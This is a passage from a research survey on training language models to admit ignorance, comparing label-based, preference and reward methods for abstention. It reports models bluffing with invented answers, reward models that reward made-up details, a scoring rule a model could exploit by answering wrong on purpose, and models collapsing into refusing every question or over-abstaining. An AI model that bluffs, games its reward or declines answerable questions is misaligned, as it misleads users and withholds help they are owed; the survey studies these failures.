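*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) took only one answer from the model for each training question. Every training example contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. This teaches the model to hedge rather than abstain, although a developer can withhold any answer that the model marks as unsure.

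The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and scored the ranking by how well it put right answers ahead of wrong ones. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 17 points. In a variant without an answer key, they sampled ten answers per question and marked as unsure the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This variant scored higher than the original in 8 of the 12 comparisons, so disagreement among a model's answers was about as useful as the answer key for choosing which questions to mark as unsure.

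Zhang and colleagues also report that the tuned models declined 87–99% of questions with false premises or no answer, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But, as with Shi and colleagues' result on SelfAware, a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia. They compared several kinds of training example, which would treat the Palau question differently:

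- **Absolute** trains the model to answer "Ngerulmud".
- **Confidence** trains it to give the same answer after saying that it is about 20% confident.
- **Multisample** turns the ten answers into ten training examples, two with the right answer and eight with "I don't know".

The table shows how often each model declined questions that neither it nor the original model could answer. The second set of questions is about scientific papers from 2023, which the researchers chose because the model could not have known about them.

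| Method | Declined, trivia | Declined, new papers | Accuracy, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 34% | 29% | 65% |
| Absolute | 48% | 34% | 71% |
| Confidence, as a percentage | 61% | 87% | 70% |
| Multisample | 68% | 86% | 69% |

Absolute and Confidence use the same cut-off, so the low cut-off can't explain why Absolute did so much worse on the new papers. Training examples that distinguish a question the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly from one it has a 90% chance of answering correctly seem to teach it more about its limits than examples that treat both questions as known.

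Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including about a quarter that it was unlikely to know. The trained model almost never abstained, and it answered only 88% of 1,000 easy questions correctly, though the original model had gotten all of them right. The researchers suspect that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. If so, human-written examples can have this effect even when every answer in them is true.

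### Supervised examples compared with preference pairs

Cheng and colleagues tested whether preference training works better than supervised examples. With a cut-off of 1.0, 55% of their TriviaQA test questions counted as unknown to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

For DPO, they first trained the model on supervised examples from half of the training questions, then built preference pairs from the other half. Each pair ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" if the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer if it didn't. They built pairs the same way to train a reward model for PPO.

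| Method | Right answers | Abstained on unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised examples | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |

DPO led to fewer of these abstentions than supervised examples but more than a prompt alone. The preference pairs probably explain both results, because they penalize "I don't know" on questions the model can answer and reward it on questions it can't. Supervised examples show only the reply to imitate, so they can't penalize a wrong one. The supervised model also declined many questions it could answer, and DPO recovered some of those answers.

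The advantage disappeared on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that the researchers had not used for training. The total there was 69.9% for supervised examples, 66.5% for DPO and 65.2% for PPO. Cheng and colleagues say this happened because preference training encouraged the model to answer more often.

The totals also depend on the strict cut-off. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, the question still counts as unknown, so abstaining on it counts as a success. To let developers choose the level of caution, the researchers trained another model on examples from all ten cut-offs, with the level stated in the prompt.

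Labels have to come from the model being trained. Using labels based on what a Mistral model knew lowered the supervised total from 74.8% to 69.0%. Labels from a Baichuan model lowered it to 61.9%, below the result for a prompt alone. This is a problem for ordinary preference datasets, which often contain replies from several other models. A pair that ranks a correct answer above "I don't know" may be right for the model that wrote the answer but teach a model that doesn't know the answer to guess.

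### Knowledge feedback

Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback replaces human votes with preference pairs based on what the model can answer. Two research groups used the name for similar methods in 2024. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, built pairs by these rules:

- If every sampled answer is right, a right answer beats "I don't know".
- If some are right, a right answer beats a wrong one.
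- If none is right, "I don't know" beats a wrong answer.

The Palau question falls under the second rule, so its pair contains no admission and gives no direct lesson about when to make one.

For questions without an answer key, the researchers used agreement among the samples. They preferred an answer to "I don't know" if more than half of the samples agreed, and "I don't know" if fewer than half did. Eight of the ten Palau answers are "Koror", so this rule would favour an answer, probably "Koror", and training on that label would reward the kind of bluff the method is meant to remove.

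Xu and colleagues used PPO to train two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the same prompts but with different reward models. One reward model was trained only on general helpfulness data, and the other was also trained on the knowledge pairs. The figures below are calculated from their published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Abstained, helpfulness only | With knowledge pairs | Wrong answers, helpfulness only | With knowledge pairs |
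|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 32% | 56% | 41% | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 12% | 32% | 37% | 18% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26% | 43% | 57% | 40% |

The share of right answers rose by 4.5 points in arithmetic and fell by less than two in the other tests. Since the algorithm and the prompts were the same, the difference in abstention comes from the preference data used to train the reward model. This is some of the best evidence that preference training has no fixed effect on admissions of inability.

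It is less clear whether the helpfulness data reduced abstention. Before this training, the model abstained on 45% of the arithmetic questions when a system prompt encouraged caution and on under 5% without that prompt. The 32% abstention rate could therefore be a fall or a rise, depending on which figure is the right baseline.

The researchers also tested whether the reward models scored an admission of inability higher than a wrong answer, a comparison most audits omit. The helpfulness reward model scored the admission higher in only 27% of pairs on GSM8K questions that the chatbot never got right, and in 50% on arithmetic questions. After training on knowledge pairs for both kinds of question, the figures were 65% and 85%. This is direct evidence of a penalty on honest admissions in mathematics, though it comes from one small, old reward model.

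*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a fuller ranking for questions that a model sometimes gets right: a right answer, then an expression of uncertainty, then a wrong answer. For the Palau question, this would place an admission below "Ngerulmud" and above "Koror", as OpenAI's published order does. But the reward models had the most difficulty learning these partly known questions. Across five chatbots, they ranked replies correctly for 58–78% of partly known questions, compared with 82–89% of unknown ones.

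Liang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict whether a model knew the answer to a question from the model's activations before it answered, with over 85% accuracy in most set-ups. They labeled only questions on which the model's five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so the result doesn't show that a model can recognize partial knowledge.

### What a model does when it has to guess

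Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why such labels work. When a training question covers familiar material, training can connect the question to what the model has already learned. When the material is unfamiliar, the model can reduce its average error by learning one blind guess for all such examples. The researchers propose that the model gives this guess whenever it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

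They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four options, while those of the model trained on the second set approached an even split between B and C.

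In one experiment, three models were trained on TriviaQA with different target answers. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer mainly to those. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned to random questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The "I don't know" examples therefore need to be attached to questions the model can't answer.

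Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. In the multiple-choice task, a right answer earned two points and a wrong one lost three, so a blind guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost three points and abstained when doing so had no penalty.

Reward models also make such guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether true or false. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

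This can make a chatbot bluff even if no rater dislikes admissions of ignorance. Suppose a small reward model learns from biographies written by a larger model. Many highly rated biographies contain facts the small model has never encountered, so it learns to reward unfamiliar details. A chatbot trained with this reward model can then score higher by inventing a birthplace than by leaving it out. In the earlier formula for missed errors, such a reward model has a low d on obscure subjects because it catches few wrong answers.

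To address this, the researchers trained a "conservative" reward model on text written by the same base model the reward model was built from. That base model makes many mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so the training examples about those subjects mostly have low scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5. An automated fact-checker scored both sets of text, adding two points for each true fact and subtracting three for each false one.

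The standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar biographies and plot summaries, while the conservative one did not. Chatbots trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer falsehoods than those trained with the standard one, and about as many true facts. When asked about the puppet show "Sam and Friends", the supervised model described a yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy, while the chatbot trained with the conservative reward model said only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

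That shorter answer has fewer details that could be wrong, but it doesn't tell the user that the model knows little about the show. The conservative reward model taught the chatbot to leave out doubtful details rather than admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues note that their explanation applies to entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions, like the Palau question here, are partly familiar.

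### Whether the model learns what it knows

A model that abstains on the right questions may have learned to detect gaps in its knowledge, or it may have learned which topics are hard. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied the difference in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to be right.

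The researchers compared these predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Consistency measures how strongly it favours any option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. If the Palau question had four options and the model put 80% on Koror and 20% on Ngerulmud, accuracy would be 0.20 and consistency 0.64.

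Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on topics held out from training. Part of the gain may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state a number but read the trained models' predictions from their activations.

The trained models did not always predict accuracy itself. The table shows the correlations for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B.

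| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test questions came from different specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Across all the data, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training questions.

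Consistency is a sensible fallback because a model that knows a subject well usually has a good reason for repeating an answer. But it can't reveal an error the model makes every time. On many medical questions, the trained model predicted a high chance of success even though it nearly always chose the wrong option. After a confident error, the chat models in Huang and colleagues' study repeated the same false answer about two-thirds of the time, so a consistency signal would miss most of those errors.

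On questions close to the training data, the models seem to use their record on similar questions to learn when to abstain. Xu and colleagues' results fit this account. After training with knowledge pairs, their model abstained more on multiplication, division and long numbers, and less on easy sums. A model can learn that pattern without checking whether it can solve a particular problem.

Yax and colleagues didn't train their models to abstain, and the trained models could no longer answer questions at all. The models were also small, and the tests excluded step-by-step reasoning. Still, the study gives a reason to test abstention training on subjects far from the training data, including questions the model consistently gets wrong. A model trained to abstain on sports trivia might learn to decline obscure football questions but still wrongly name Koror as the capital of Palau.

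### Changing the labels

Ordinary preference data contains little information about what a model knows. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a family of language models. The developers sampled four replies to each prompt, had another model score them for helpfulness or safety, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. If a prompt asks for a country's capital and all four replies are wrong, one of them still becomes the preferred reply.

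The developers also discarded pairs in which one reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to prevent the model from learning a preference for length. This precaution is reasonable, but it would also remove most pairs that compare a one-sentence admission with a long invented answer. The remaining data might then contain few examples that would teach the model either to prefer or to avoid admissions.

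AI judges can also favour hedged replies. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset of replies about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The gap was smaller for the share of replies with at least one hedge, which was 60.6% of preferred replies and 55.5% of rejected ones. Many of the expressions were words such as "suggests", which may reflect the usual style of image descriptions more than honest doubt. DPO on these pairs could still encourage hedging, whereas the text datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied slightly favoured replies with less hedging.

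The same preference algorithm can raise or lower abstention, depending on whether the labels rank abstaining above answering, and for which questions. A developer can therefore correct the labels without replacing the algorithm, or repair an existing reward model as Fein and colleagues did.

Several newer methods adapt the labels to the information available to the model. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) is for models that answer using retrieved documents. It sorts questions into four groups, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it, and trains the model to abstain only when neither the model nor the documents have the answer. Franzone and colleagues obtained 1,220 usable preference pairs without sampling what the model knows, because their legal labels depend only on the documents.

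*REIN* (2026) updates its labels during training because the model's abilities change as it learns. It samples a group of answers to each question and rewards "I don't know" only if none of them is right. Larger groups are more likely to contain a right answer, so they teach the model to attempt more questions. If the model gets a question right one time in five, a group of four contains a right answer 59% of the time, and a group of 16 does 97% of the time.

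*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses DPO and two related methods to train models when to answer questions about images and when to decline, partly because supervised examples alone often make models decline too much.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze experimented with Qwen3-8B, which readily made up details about researchers who didn't exist. The preference labels favored informative answers over claims not to know the person when the question was about a well-known real person, and the reverse when the person was invented. A reward model consisting of one small trained layer on top of the unchanged Qwen model learned to pick the preferred reply in every pair.

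Even with good labels, the first attempts at training made the chatbot start to deny knowing real people. The mix of real and invented people was unbalanced, and the chatbot was rewarded for pushing its score as high as possible. kalomaze then balanced the two groups and changed the goal to matching the typical score range of preferred replies. After about 300 training steps, the chatbot questioned whether the invented people existed more often, without losing answers about real people as it had before.

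The labels were still based on fame rather than on what Qwen had learned. The real people came from a list of frequently viewed Wikipedia pages, and the rest were fictional. A real but obscure person, such as a village schoolteacher from 1911, belongs to neither group, and a model trained on these pairs might wrongly treat that person as fictional.

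## Rewards that give abstention its own score

Methods that label questions as known or unknown to the model need many samples from it, and the labels go out of date as the model learns. A developer can instead change the reward in reinforcement learning. A grader still checks every answer, as in ordinary RLVR, but "I don't know" receives a different score from a wrong answer.

### Where answering starts to pay

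Kalai and colleagues start from a threshold and work out the penalty it requires. A developer who sets the penalty needs the reverse. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The abstention threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 75% when L = 3. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, answering it earns an average of 0.2 points when L = 1 and loses an average of 0.6 when L = 3. Setting L = 0 gives the binary reward, which has a threshold of zero and so makes every guess worthwhile.

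A developer can also fix the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, so it scores better than abstaining when p is above (1 + a) / 2. Setting a to 0.5 puts this threshold at 75%, as L = 3 does, and setting a to −0.5 puts it at 25%.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest way to use the formula is to tell an already trained model the penalty for an error. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this with 11 frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt allowed abstention and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

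The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by declining every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override what training has taught. They blame both RLHF, which can treat abstaining as unhelpful, and RLVR, which rewards it no more than an error. Testing finished models can't separate the effects of the two methods. Not every 2025 model behaved this way, since GPT-5-mini declined 63% of Kalai and colleagues' factual questions with no stated penalty.

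### One point, nothing, or minus one

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, its average is below zero, so abstaining becomes more likely; when right answers outnumber wrong ones, it becomes less likely. The same reward can thus encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

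The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions for models that answer using retrieved documents. An AI judge marked the answers. The table shows results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, including two runs with a different reward for abstaining. In the binary run, abstaining lost a point, as an error did.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
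| Binary reward | none | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining costs 0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the binary reward, the neutral reward halved errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than four percentage points. The drop in right answers was larger when averaged over CRAG and three tests that the researchers had not used for training, from 52.2% with the binary reward to 44.4% with the neutral one, while errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

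Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they judged the runs by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that also gives abstaining zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the run that gave abstaining half a point would have scored higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The choice of reward depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, which the experiment can't determine.

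The model learned to abstain selectively. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K, which was not part of its training, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and answered 84.6% correctly. A version trained on supervised "I don't know" examples from CRAG declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

The study also compares the effects of preference training and a correctness reward on abstention. Without retrieved documents, Llama abstained on an average of 14.8% of questions across the four tests before training, 21.5% after an RLHF run, and 0% after training with the binary reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 15.9%, 15.7% and 0.8%. In this comparison, only the binary reward removed almost all abstention, though other preference data could have given a different result, as Xu and colleagues' two reward models did.

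### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in smaller steps, using two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option to MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite right | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen abstained |
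|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a threshold of 25% gives no reason to abstain, and neither model abstained. Above that threshold, Qwen became steadily more cautious, while Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. The test set had only about 100 questions, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be chance.

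The models' starting accuracy may explain these results. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen on 71%. Granite stopped answering most questions once the threshold passed 48%, but no threshold in the table passed Qwen's 71%.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward had no effect on Granite's abstention at first. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reply that the model almost never produces. So Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

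They count this as a success because the untrained model had been wrong on 54% of questions and right on 46%. But reinforcement learning without the examples, at a somewhat higher reward for abstaining, produced 66% right answers and 34% wrong ones. Compared with that run, the version that learned to abstain had 31 percentage points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones. The random labels may be part of the reason, since Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on randomly assigned "I don't know" answers abstains about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

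### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. Abstaining always earns zero, and the developer sets the penalty L to suit the use, perhaps 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from islanders' statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the error rate fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

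The model trained with a penalty of 20 points per error abstained on every puzzle, which earns zero points, although a better policy existed. When the researchers scored all the models under that same penalty, the one trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle.

On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B responded more gradually.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
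| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors with very little loss. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got 95.8% of the rest right, above the 91% threshold.

The researchers also tried to train one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, an ability that Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for a single penalty.

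Developers can also use abstentions to decide which questions are worth more computation. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers asked it the same question again, and its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

### Why a model may abstain on everything

Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov set out to predict these collapses before training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Setting the threshold L / (1 + L) equal to that average gives

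L = 0.701 / (1 − 0.701) = 2.34

They predicted that the model would keep answering at penalties below this value and stop answering above it. Each run lasted 100 steps, with two runs at the lowest penalty and two at the highest.

| Penalty relative to 2.34 | Penalty | Threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
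| Four times | 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more in both |

At four times the predicted value, the models declined even problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, where answering was very likely worth more than abstaining. At the lower penalties, the models kept answering most of the problems they had little chance of solving.

The threshold formula treats each question separately, but training changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. Suppose a model gets seven of ten problems right 95% of the time and the other three right 20% of the time. The best policy at any threshold between 20% and 95% is to answer the seven and decline the three. But if each update shifts the model's willingness to answer equally on all ten, what it learns depends only on its average chance of being right, which is 72.5%. The model then learns to answer all ten at a threshold of 50%,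 which is below that average, and to decline all ten at a threshold of 80%, which is above it.

This kind of collapse is hard to reverse. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same reward, and there is no correct answer for training to reinforce.

The model in the run at 1.25 times the predicted value kept answering because it got better at mathematics. Its accuracy when it answered passed the 75% threshold within 40 steps, while answers were still common. At four times the value, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% before the model stopped answering, short of the 90% needed. The paper's title refers to this race between improving and giving up. Dropping hard problems does not fully explain the improvement, because accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained.

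The same account fits the other studies. Granite collapsed when the threshold passed its average accuracy. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but was back to 10% by step 300. Apparently it still gave enough answers for training to reward them. The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered.

The hard CRAG questions and the puzzles show that collapse isn't inevitable above the average and that models can sort questions below it. Sorting is probably easier when the difficulty is visible in the question, as when a puzzle has more people and more tangled statements. In the GSM8K run at 1.25 times the predicted penalty, the model had begun to sort. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. These runs were short and used a small model, and the two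 middle penalties had one run each.

The account also suggests fixing this by starting with a lenient reward and tightening it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task where the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The safe reply was to bluff by answering "it follows", which earned reward even without a proof. Answering "it doesn't follow" earned reward only if the model supported it with a list that a program could check.

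For three models trained on the strict reward from the start, the rate of honest verdicts on problems where the conclusion did not follow fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end. In three runs that began with a more lenient stage, the rate never fell below 67% under the same strict reward. An equivalent schedule for abstention would start with a small penalty and raise it when the model's accuracy passes the next threshold. The researchers did not test this, but they cite KARL, a method whose developers separated the two stages after finding that a fixed three-valued reward locked in early abstention.

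### Adjusting the reward to the question

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of each question. GRPO already samples a group of replies to each question, eight in their case, so the share of attempted answers that are right gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that an attempt is right. TIAR first scores the replies as TruthRL does, then adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for each abstention.

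Suppose the eight replies are one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. One of the four attempts was right, so each abstention gets a bonus of 0.5. If every attempt had been right, each abstention would have lost one point.

The bonus is added after GRPO has compared the replies' rewards with the group's average. If it were part of the reward, it would raise the average on hard questions and so reduce the credit for a rare right answer. In a run that included the bonus in the reward, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary three-valued reward.

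Pan and colleagues object that the ordinary reward applies the same 50% threshold to every question. Their bonus doesn't change that threshold, because 1 − 2p is zero when p is 50%. It strengthens the existing incentive to abstain below 50% and answer above it. That might help a model decide which questions to answer, but it doesn't make the model more cautious about serious errors.

The TIAR paper trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on AbstentionBench. The main score, F1, is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions that call for it and on few others. The Llama model trained with TIAR scored higher than the one trained with the ordinary reward on 17 of the 31 question sets, and their average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Two equally good methods would split the sets about evenly, so this is little evidence of an improvement. Each result comes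 from a single training run. A bonus of 0.3 times the usual size did worse than either the full bonus or none, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

### Scoring stated confidence instead

A model can also be honest about doubt without ever abstaining, if it gives each answer with an accurate probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The Brier rule penalizes a forecast by the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Their method, RLCR, subtracts this penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

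reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

The best policy is to state the true probability. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. In general, the average reward is

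p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward's slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the average reward peaks at q = p. At that peak, it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic scoring rule lacks this second property because its penalty for a wrong answer, −log(1 − q), has no upper limit. An answer that is right half the time and is honestly given with 50% confidence earns about −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero. A model could therefore raise its reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

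The formula also shows why RLCR gives a model no reason to abstain. The average reward p² is never below zero, so even a hopeless guess is not penalized if the model reports that it is hopeless. A perfectly trained model asked for the hash of "gremlin" could give a random string and report 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. On the standard test, the model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate as the one trained with ordinary RLVR (62.1% versus 63.0%), and its calibration error was much lower (0.03 versus 0.37). The RLVR model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

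Most of the improvement came from the change in reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty before rating its confidence lowered its error only to 0.34, which fits Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that instructions have little effect.

On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with RLVR and 0.40 before training. The RLCR error is still large, an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

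A developer can turn these ratings into abstentions by withholding every answer rated below a cut-off. The cut-off can differ between a doctor and a quiz player without retraining, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with an RLCR-style model on competition mathematics, the two approaches scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized.

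### Answers that no program can check

All these rewards depend on a grader that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model gave almost no right answers and abstained about 96% of the time, probably because such a checker rejects right answers that are worded differently from the key. If the checker accepts only 60% of right answers, a model facing a 50% threshold must be right 83% of the time for answering to match the expected reward of abstaining, and if it accepts fewer than half, answering always has a lower expected reward.

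Most tasks in preference training have no key at all. A user may want a summary of a contract or advice on a sore knee, and the grade comes from a rater who, as in the earlier formula for missed errors, accepts every right answer but catches only a share d of the wrong ones. An answer then costs L only when it is wrong and the rater notices, so answering pays when

p > 1 − 1 / (d × (1 + L))

With a penalty of 3 and a rater who catches every error, the threshold is 75%, as before. It falls to 50% if the rater catches half the errors, and to zero if the rater catches a quarter. When the rater catches half, a developer could restore the 75% threshold by raising the penalty to 7, but would first have to know what share of errors the rater misses. That share can also change during training, as it did in Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment. With a penalty of 3, the change they measured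 would lower the threshold from 58% to 29%.

Long answers raise another difficulty, because a biography can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about their education. Kang and colleagues' scoring of biographies, at two points for a true fact and minus three for a false one, suggests how to extend a three-valued reward. Leaving out a detail earns zero, so including it pays only if

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0

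which means that the detail has to be more than 60% likely to be true. This applies an abstention threshold to each claim instead of the whole answer. It still requires a grader that can check each claim, which is easier for a birthplace than for advice about a sore knee.

Like Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model, such a reward teaches a model to leave out doubtful facts rather than admit that it lacks them. To teach the model to admit this, a developer would have to give each admission a small reward of its own and check that the model really lacks the fact. Without that check, the model could earn rewards by listing facts it claims to lack.

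## The cost of abstaining too often

A model rewarded for admitting ignorance may admit it too often. Some of the rewards described above led models to decline every question, which any developer would notice. A model that declines a tenth of the questions it could have answered is easy to miss because it still looks careful.

### Counting the losses

Three numbers describe how a model abstains:

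- **Coverage** is the share of all questions that it answers.
- **Accuracy on answered questions** is the share of those answers that are right.
- **The over-abstention rate** is the share it declines of the questions it would have answered correctly.

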